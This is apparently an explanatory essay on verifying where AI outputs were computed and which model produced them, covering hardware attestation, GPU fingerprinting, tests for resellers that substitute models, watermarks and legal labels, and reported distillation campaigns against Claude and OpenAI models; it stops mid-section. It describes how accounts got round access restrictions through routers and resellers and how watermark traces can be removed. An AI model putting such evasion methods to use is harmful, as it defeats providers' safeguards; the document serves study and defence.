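A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. It can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies both the hardware and the software it is running.

Suppose Tarn's developer used one to answer the company in Munich. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and settings in the protected environment and signs it. The company's own program checks the signature, compares the hash with the published version and sends the prompt only if they match. The company would know that the expected software was handling its prompt. If the hash also covered the weights, it would also know that the model was Tarn 2.

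A hash of a server's software and settings does not show where the server is, because identical software and settings have the same hash in Stockholm and in Virginia. The settings might include a region name, but the hash would show only that somebody had typed it in. Alpay and Alpay make the same point about Nvidia's attestation system, which establishes a GPU's identity and configuration but not its location.

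A customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider can check an attestation, but must still trust the companies that made the chips. According to Intel's documentation, trust in a protected GPU depends on the protected environment of the server's main processor, which manages the connection to the GPU. Intel can check the GPU's evidence with its own verifier, but it gets the correct values for comparison from Nvidia.

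Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined what four large providers offered as of September 2026:

| Provider | Protected computing for customers who run their own software | Protected computing for answers from its model API |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, with an attestation service | No |
| Amazon | Yes, on ordinary processors | No |
| Anthropic | None documented | None documented |
| OpenAI | None documented | None documented |

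Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips can produce signed reports of their state, but none of these four providers passes the reports on to its API users. The comparison doesn't cover Microsoft, Apple or Meta. Ansari thinks the four could offer protected environments for computing model answers within two or three years, because the technology exists and they only have to build it into their products.

Even then, an attestation made when the server starts would cover the software, not each answer. To cover an answer, the hardware would have to sign a certificate linking one prompt, one set of weights, the software configuration and one output. None of the four offers this, and Ansari thinks it needs more research. Anthropic and Google attach signatures to their models' reasoning, but these let the provider confirm that its own model wrote the text. They don't record the machine or identify its location.

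If such certificates became available, combining them with timed replies would give fairly direct evidence of where an answer was computed. For example, suppose a chip signed the Munich company's answer at 10:02 on 14 September, and the same chip replied to a landmark in Stockholm within 1 millisecond at 10:00 and again at 10:05. The chip was within 100 kilometres of Stockholm both times, and nobody could have moved it to Virginia and back in between. For a training run, the checks could be less frequent, because moving 2,048 GPUs takes days. But every chip in the cluster would need checking, and the signed records would have to link the chips to that run's checkpoints.

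### Showing that something was not done at a site

It is harder to show that a computation did not happen at a site, because that requires accounting for everything the machines there did. Signed workload records could help. These are logs in which the hardware signs a description of each job, so the operator can't rewrite them later.

The hardware that Petrie and colleagues propose would keep such records. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and observe the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign claims about the chip's work without revealing the details. By combining claims from many chips, an operator could prove that the chips had never been used to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Manufacturers don't sell chips with this system, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on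 security.

Someone might suspect that Tarn 2 spent its last week of training at a data centre in Sweden. That week's work took 2,048 chips × 24 hours × 7 days = 344,064 chip-hours. Suppose the Swedish site has 2,048 chips of the same type, and signed records show that they ran other customers' jobs for 97% of that week. The unexplained 3% is about 10,300 chip-hours, far too little for that week's training.

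That conclusion also requires the list of chips to be complete, because a second room full of unregistered GPUs would not appear in any signed record. The records must cover the whole week, since a chip that stopped signing for two days could have run any job in that time. The job descriptions must also be specific enough to exclude Tarn 2. An entry that reads only "training, 40,000 chip-hours" would not be specific enough. The re-run method from Scher and Thiergart has a similar weakness, but signed records would at least reduce the number of jobs that a verifier has to repeat.

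Tarn's developer would probably find it easier to account for its own run, which requires neither the Swedish data centre's cooperation nor a complete list of the centre's chips. If signed records from the Finnish chips covered every step from the first checkpoint to the last, and timed replies placed those chips in Finland throughout, that would rule out any part of the run having taken place in Sweden.

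All these signatures can be trusted only if the chips' private keys stay secret. People with physical access to the hardware have more opportunities to extract a key or interfere with what the chip measures. A data centre's operator has that access and is often the party whose claim is in dispute. Petrie and colleagues therefore want to seal the chips in enclosures that erase their keys if anyone tampers with them. Ansari found no method of checking a model's use, including attestation, that was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The risk is much smaller in an ordinary commercial dispute, but an investigator should still ask who could have opened the servers and whether anyone inspected them afterwards.

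## What an output shows about the machine and system that made it

Most customers never get a signed hardware record, but the wording of the answer they receive can depend slightly on the chip that computed it.

### Why two chips give different numbers

Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

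- **Largest first:** 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
- **Smallest first:** 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model does billions of additions for each token, and a GPU splits them among thousands of small processors. The split depends on the chip's design, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the machine processes together). The number format matters too. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

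In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used two Nvidia chips to add up 10,000 products that should total exactly 1. The result was 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

Usually the model still picks the same word, but a tiny difference can matter when two words are nearly tied. The same team asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup (it didn't). The probability of "Yes" was 38% on an A100 system, 50% on an H100 system and 56% on a second H100 system with different software. The difference between the two H100 systems shows that software alone can change the answer. The A100 system used a third combination of software, so its lower figure may not be due to the chip.

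Once one word of an answer differs, the rest often does too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), with BF16 the outputs of models that write out long reasoning diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem.

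### Identifying the chip from the output

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tried to identify the chip a model ran on from the model's outputs. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

Their main method uses logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. The tester runs a known model on every candidate set-up, asks it for random words and trains a classifier on patterns in the binary digits of the scores. The tester then applies the classifier to scores from the service in question, so the text of an answer is not enough.

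| Model | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | A100 or A6000 | 100% | 50% |
| The same | 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three versions of the software | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| A language model on rented cloud GPUs | 16 combinations of L40 or A40, number format, software and division of work | 99.1% | 6.3% |
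| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Eight combinations of AMD MI300X, H100, L40 or A40 and number format | 97.3% | 12.5% |

In the 18-way test, the classifier identified every BF16 set-up correctly. With FP16, which rounds more finely, it was right only 64% to 74% of the time. In the last test, the chips also ran in groups of different sizes, so the classifier may have relied partly on group size.

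The team also tested eight image-recognition models. For these models, it could make "border" pictures that the same model might label a frog on one set-up and a plane on another. Its methods distinguished an A100 from an RTX 8000, but not an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which has a similar design. The 100% accuracy reported for classifying image models' scores is less impressive than it sounds, because the team trained and tested the classifier on the same pictures.

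The paper also reports results up to three times better than chance without access to the model, but these experiments tested for number formats rather than chips. The team trained a classifier on some models and tried it on others. For language models, the classifier chose the right one of four formats between 23% and 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and it still needed the scores. The paper therefore doesn't show that anyone can identify the chip behind an unfamiliar model.

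Wimbauer and colleagues identified a system's hardware and software without using the token scores. They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six versions of the software for one step of the computation, and three GPU types (H100, A100 and L4), then sent each system thousands of prompts, many of them yes-or-no questions. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a classifier identified the GPU type, the serving program and the other software every time for three small models. As few as 113 prompts were enough.

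Chat services usually choose among the likely tokens at random, which hides much of the pattern. Average accuracy in identifying the GPU type fell to 78% at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% by chance. When the team trained the classifier at one temperature and tested it at another, accuracy was only 34% to 42%.

The tester must also know the model and its hidden instructions, and build a copy of every candidate system. Wimbauer and colleagues call this infeasible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Providers could also remove the pattern. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different types of GPU.

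### Why the type of chip is weak evidence of place

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that rounding patterns identify a model of GPU but not an individual GPU. Nvidia sells the same chips to data centres in many countries, so H100s in Stockholm and Virginia running the same software would leave the same pattern.

Suppose Tarn's provider claims that it computed an answer in Stockholm, and the only alternative is Virginia. H100s make up 80% of its chips in Stockholm and 40% in Virginia. A perfect test would be twice as likely to identify an H100 if the claim were true as if it were false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 2, so identifying an H100 would only weakly support the claim.

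A realistic test would give even less. Suppose it is right 60% of the time and names each of two wrong types 20% of the time:

- Probability of the result "H100" if the answer came from Stockholm: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- Probability of the same result if it came from Virginia: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36
- Likelihood ratio: 0.52 ÷ 0.36 = 1.4

The calculation also depends on which chips are at each site, and outsiders rarely know that. Chip type is more useful for refuting a claim. If a provider claims that an output was computed in Stockholm, but its inventory lists only H100s there and a reliable test finds that the output came from an L4, either the inventory or the claim is probably wrong.

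Identifying an individual chip would be much better evidence, but ordinary outputs aren't enough to do it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wrote a program that makes the parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed. Among 24 H200 chips, one run of about three seconds identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

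Tee and Happel want to use this in timed location checks instead of a secret key, which somebody might extract. The manufacturer would have to record each chip's fingerprint before selling it, and the owner would have to run the program on request. They haven't yet shown that the fingerprint stays constant as a chip ages or heats up, or that nobody can simulate it.

### Testing which model answered

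A true statement about where Tarn 2 runs doesn't show where an answer was computed if a different model wrote it. The risk is greatest with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. The study found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers.

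The team tested 24 endpoints, each an address that offers one model, from three of the services. It sent them a set of diagnostic prompts and compared their answers with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test. Two advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

To measure the method's errors, the team set up six endpoints with known models. The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so false alarms can't account for 11 failures.

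Passing the test is weaker evidence. All three services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model scored about 37% on medical exam questions through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The services may have changed something other than the model, or the test may have missed a substitution.

Another approach is to collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed this method and published a million model outputs for testing it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the method often failed to detect a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance.

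Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 text samples from each version, but these were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. At temperature zero, answers from the team's own copies of two models never exactly matched those from various API services across 100 prompts. The team attributed this to differences in GPU computation and in the providers' software.

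*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler prompts. Models asked to pick a random number, letter or colour tend to favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 per question from a trusted service. The researchers tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models whose costs they examined, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

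The test's main weakness is that a changed setting can look like a changed model. Even minor changes, such as a neutral extra instruction or a slightly different temperature, caused frequent false alarms for some models. With larger changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, the test rejected it every time, although it was the right model. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

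*API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to allow for honest differences in settings and to detect services that use a different model for only some of their answers. It first adjusts for the apparent temperature of the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very improbable for the claimed model. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time.

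When a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods never did in the settings where the company compared them. But the detection rate can depend on the type of request. When an earlier version of the same model, on its developer's own platform, supplied a quarter of the answers, the test caught it 78% of the time with short answers at a fixed temperature, but only 7% of the time with longer answers at the provider's default settings. The tester needs the claimed model's weights, so the method can't check private models such as Claude.

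Token counts are easier to obtain, because many services report how many tokens a prompt contained. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested them as a clue on 24 pairs of endpoints with 4,320 calls. It found that matching counts indicated that two endpoints split text into tokens the same way, but rejected them as a test of whether two models belonged to the same family.

OpenAI has offered a field called "system_fingerprint". According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), it is meant to help customers track changes that could make identical requests give different answers. A new value suggests that OpenAI changed something, but it doesn't identify a data centre.

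Identifying the model can narrow down a little where an output was computed. If only the developer and two cloud companies host the model, one of their data centres probably computed the output. If anyone can download the model, the output could have come from almost anywhere.

### Content Credentials, watermarks and labels

Some files have a provenance mark, which is either metadata attached to the file or a watermark hidden in its content. The main marks and legal requirements differ in what they record:

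| Mark or law | Provider | System | Time | Place of computation | After a screenshot or re-save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | The organisation that signed | Name of the software, often with its version | Optional | No standard field | Usually lost |
| SynthID-type watermark | Implied by the key that detects it | Not normally | No | No | Often survives |
| China's hidden label | Name or code | Not required | Not required | Not required | Usually lost, as it is metadata |
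| California's hidden label | Name | Name and version | Date and time | Not required | Should be very hard to remove, where feasible |
| EU AI Act's marking rule | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Should be robust, where feasible |

**Content Credentials.** These follow a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. Suppose Tarn's developer also sells an image generator, and the company in Munich uses it to make a picture. The picture's credentials might contain:

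- **Signer:** the developer's name, with the country code IE for Ireland
- **Software:** Tarn Image 1.2
- **Action:** created by a trained model
- **Time:** 14 September 2026, 10:02 UTC, with a signature from an independent time-stamping service
- **Hash:** computed from the picture

"IE" is the signing company's country. The field would be the same whether GPUs in Stockholm or Virginia had made the picture. A camera can add its GPS coordinates to a photograph, but an image generator has no standard field for its data centre. The developer could add one, but it would only be the developer's own statement, like an entry in its log. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true.

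If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record and can keep the old one. Other software often deletes the credentials. If it keeps them but changes the picture, the hash in the credentials no longer matches the picture. A screenshot is a new file with no credentials, although some providers keep a copy of the original credentials and use a watermark to find them.

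Google's SynthID watermarks pictures by making changes that people can't see, and watermarks text by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. In a simpler text watermark, a secret key determines which half of the possible tokens are favoured at each step, and the model picks those tokens more often than it otherwise would.

In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured, give or take 7. Chance would produce 130 or more in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts. In a 20-token text, the same share is 13 favoured tokens, and chance would produce 13 or more about one time in eight. The method is therefore much more reliable for an essay than for a single sentence.

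A watermark in a text's wording survives when someone copies the text into an email, but translation or thorough rewriting can remove it. An image watermark can survive cropping and compression, but not every edit. Google has published its text method for other developers to use with their own keys, so the key, rather than the method, identifies the provider.

**Labels required by law.** China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains a marker that AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number. California's AI Transparency Act requires pictures, video and audio from large providers to carry the details in the table and a unique identifier, either in the file or through a link. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated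 text, pictures, audio and video so that software can detect them as artificial.

The content number or unique identifier is the most useful item for a location claim. If the provider stores it with the request number, an investigator can find the log entry for that picture, which may include the region.

A missing mark is hardly evidence of anything, because the provider may never have added one or someone may have removed it. Anyone can edit unsigned metadata, so an investigator should check an unsigned label against the provider's records.

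### Asking the chatbot where it is

A language model's input normally includes nothing about the machine it runs on. If a chatbot confidently names a city when asked where it is running, it may be repeating news stories about its developer's data centres from its training text, or using the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the provider adds to a conversation. It may also have made the answer up.

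Copies of Tarn 2 in Stockholm and Virginia have the same weights. With the same prompt and settings, they would be about equally likely to answer "Virginia", so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Models give unreliable answers even about themselves. Cai and colleagues asked several models who they were and who had developed them, 500 times each. The answers gave only general facts, such as the name of the model family. Fewer than 5% of attempts to get technical details, such as the number of parameters, succeeded. The team then gave three other companies' models the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and the models generally answered as if this were true. A model may name the wrong company even without such an instruction, and this error can be a clue to its training data.

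A chatbot's answer about where it runs is better evidence if the provider has put the region in the system prompt, but even then it only repeats the provider's statement. Some chatbots can also run programs, and a program could look up the IP address of the machine it runs on. The address is evidence about that machine, which may be in a different data centre from the GPUs that compute the answers. The program's raw output is worth saving because the chatbot may summarise it wrongly.

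## Tracing training data to the model or the people that produced it

Developers commonly train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. They distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of doing in 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged

In a letter to a congressional committee dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid their source, according to The News. OpenAI added that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the outputs were meant to train the next version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms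 of stealing their data* reported that the letter also described networks of unauthorised resellers.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) of such attacks and gave numbers. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, according to Lawfare. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made claims about seven companies. In the table, an exchange is one prompt and its answer, and most of the figures are minimums.

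| Statement | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not stated | See above |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated | See above |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 3,500 at the peak |
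| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 1,500 |

The other two companies in the September report, SenseTime and MiniMax, have no totals.

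Both Alibaba totals could be right, although they look inconsistent. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter fell within the September report's period, 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. That is about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The September report describes two main pools of accounts but gives a size for only one, nearly 5,000.

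In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata (technical details that accompany a prompt), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In September, Anthropic said one of Alibaba's pools had used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and connections that passed through ordinary homes.

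For MiniMax, part of the evidence was timing. The traffic fitted the company's public product plans, and nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Timing is weaker evidence than metadata that identifies an employee, because many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

Neither of Anthropic's statements includes the metadata, IP addresses, payment records or account names, and the prompt in the February statement only approximates the real ones. Anthropic has good reason to withhold these details, since they would help the companies avoid detection next time. But the September report lists web domains and a network address for an unrelated network of fake dating apps, and nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Outsiders therefore can't check how Anthropic attributed the traffic.

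None of the three companies had responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba had not responded to the June letter when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that the Americans wanted to curb China's progress. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that in September Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request outside business hours.

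China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was a common and neutral practice, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The second point is about whether distillation is wrong and has no bearing on whether these companies did it.

DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplementary material, it said that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of the main training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. But it also said that some of the web pages it used contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

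### Requested, used, and by whom

The accusations combine three claims: that somebody requested the outputs, that somebody used them in training, and that a named company did it.

Anthropic's logs record the requests directly, so there is little reason to doubt that it received millions of them. It is less obvious that they were for distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that US agencies recommend looking for, such as round-the-clock use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, but a company that runs a customer-service bot on Claude might show both.

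A provider can't see whether a customer trains a model on its outputs, because the training happens on the customer's machines. The customer might have collected the outputs only to compare them with its own model's. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows. It gives a better clue for SenseTime, which it says used Claude to write its distillation program and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs probably contain some of SenseTime's training code, which is about as close to direct evidence of training as a provider can get.

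The size of the collection helps to show what kind of training is plausible. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to 150 million tokens. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion for V3's main run, about 100,000 times as many. But fine-tuning needs much less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples from R1, so 150,000 good examples could matter a lot at that stage. "DeepSeek trained on Claude" could therefore be true of the fine-tuning even if the exchanges had almost no effect on the main run.

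Naming the company is difficult because resellers mix their customers' traffic. One reseller in the February statement ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing every exchange from such an account to one company would overstate that company's total. The accounts' apparent locations don't identify the company either. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

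The company that trained on an output also may not be the one that requested it. Anthropic says data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a trade in logs from legitimate accounts. An investigator who traced those accounts would find the people who used them, not the company that trained on the logs.

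### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026, three US agencies went further than Anthropic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, listed the American models that some of the companies had used, and matched several of those models to the Chinese models they had helped to train.

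The advisory's claim about DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed, so most of them can't have been used to train the original R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have had the later versions in mind.

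The entry for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without opening an account, fraudulent or not.

The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had reported that researchers saw no evidence for distillation claims about this model. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the agencies' claim. It says only one distillation case involved Fable or Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but readers can't tell whether they do.

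The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is simpler. Musk admitted under cross-examination that it had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to an OpenAI announcement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. His admission covers both what was done and which company did it, without any need to interpret metadata. A specific enough admission in a company's own paper would be just as good. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had described using "external data" to improve R1, but external data doesn't have to come from a competitor's model.

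### Looking for traces in the finished model

Outsiders can't see the logs, but they can test the model. This is easiest when they can download it, as with many of the Chinese models.

**Watermarks.** A model that trains on enough watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the tokens that the watermark's secret key favours, even though nobody has watermarked its own outputs. Researchers call such training text "radioactive".

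In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a model. They used a Llama chat model to generate about 100,000 watermarked pairs of instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text, and used the watermark's key to check which tokens the second model was more likely to produce. They counted each combination of a token and the words before it only once, because a few common phrases could otherwise produce a high score by chance.

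Researchers with access to the second model's weights could detect that it had been trained on watermarked text even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The p-value was below 0.00001, so a model with no exposure to the watermark would score that high less than once in 100,000 tests.

The test can detect such a small effect because it combines a large number of tokens. Suppose the key favours half of all tokens and the tester checks a million distinct combinations. A model that was not trained on the watermarked text would pick about 500,000 favoured tokens, give or take 500. A model that picks favoured tokens 50.3% of the time would reach 503,000, which is 3,000 more than expected and six times that margin. A count that high would occur by chance in about one in a billion tests, even though the preference is too small for a reader to notice.

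The provider must have watermarked its outputs before anyone collected them, and neither of Anthropic's statements reports a test of this kind. The trace can also be removed. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this either by rewriting the training text or by correcting the finished model's word choices. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a company is innocent. If the test is positive, there is strong evidence that the model trained on watermarked text, but that text could have come from a reseller's logs or from web pages where users had posted it.

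**Planted examples.** A provider can also put something distinctive in its answers and check whether it turns up in another model. Suppose Tarn's developer invents 1,000 meaningless phrases of the same type. It picks one at random, includes it in answers to suspicious accounts, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures the probability a suspect model assigns to each phrase. If the model was not trained on any of them, the planted phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. With three separate sets, the chance of all three planted phrases ranking first is one in a billion.

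It is hard to get a model to memorise a planted phrase. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, added made-up sequences to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length sequences were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. When long sequences were repeated 1,000 times, the detection test scored a planted sequence above an unplanted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models memorise more, but developers routinely delete repeated text, so a phrase that appears 1,000 times might be removed before training.

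Google tried something similar on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in 2010. It linked about 100 made-up search terms to unrelated web pages and had its engineers search for them on laptops with Microsoft's browser software. Bing later showed the same pages for seven to nine of the terms, which coincidence could not explain. But Microsoft said that Bing had learned from the clicks of users who agreed to share their browsing data, which is different from copying Google's results directly. The planted terms proved where the results came from but not how Bing got them, and the same would be true of a planted phrase that reached a model through somebody's chat logs.

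**Similarity.** If the provider prepared nothing in advance, investigators can only compare how the two models write. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, tried this in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025). It trained three classifiers on text from four families of models, including OpenAI's, and attributed a text to a family only when all three agreed. Together, the classifiers attributed 74.2% of the texts from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI.

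Copyleaks reported a false-positive rate of 0.04% for texts from the four model families its classifiers had been trained on. That rate measures how often the software confuses Claude with Gemini, for example. It can't be used as the chance of wrongly accusing DeepSeek, which depends on how often an independently trained model would happen to write like ChatGPT. Estimating that would require testing many models whose training data are known.

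Copyleaks' method apparently missed a case of distillation. It found almost no match between Microsoft's phi-4 and any of the four families, even though Microsoft has said that it trained phi-4 largely on synthetic data and used GPT-4 as a teacher. I expect the method also finds matches where there was no distillation, since a model can pick up ChatGPT's style from the web.

Style can also pass through several models. According to a report that Tom's Hardware cites, Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi had learned some features of Claude's style, Inkling could have acquired them without Thinking Machines prompting Claude.

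The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* includes a separate allegation that DeepSeek trained a model on banned Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia. None of these tests would help to check that allegation.

### When a model gives the wrong name

The most popular evidence of distillation is a screenshot of a chatbot identifying itself as a competitor's model. In December 2024, a user asked DeepSeek's V3 eight times what model it was, and five of the answers were ChatGPT.

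A model's claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence that its developer distilled ChatGPT, because the web has been full of ChatGPT's answers since 2023. People post them on forums, in articles and as screenshots, and many include a phrase such as "as an AI language model developed by OpenAI". A new model has no such presence on the web before its release. If its developer doesn't teach it a name, "ChatGPT" is a plausible continuation of "I am an AI assistant called". DeepSeek's remark about OpenAI's answers on web pages fits this explanation. A developer that had distilled ChatGPT could also easily delete every mention of the name before training.

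*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li et al., 2024) found that seven of 27 models were confused about their identity. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confusion came from models making things up, not from developers reusing one another's models.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how hard it is to interpret these mistakes. In December 2023, it refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT outputs from the web. That was plausible then and may well be true, but Musk later admitted that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. His admission doesn't show that the engineer was wrong about 2023. The refusal would have looked the same either way, which is why it was never good evidence for either explanation.

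Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar with some users' requests. If "Kimi" called itself Claude during those ten days, Claude may have written the answer, which would then show nothing about Kimi's training data. A tester can rule this out by downloading Kimi's weights and asking the same question offline.

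### Contracts and payslips

Paperwork is usually the best evidence for tracing data that people made. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), by the *TIME* reporter Billy Perrigo, drew on interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and the outsourcing company Sama, including workers' payslips.

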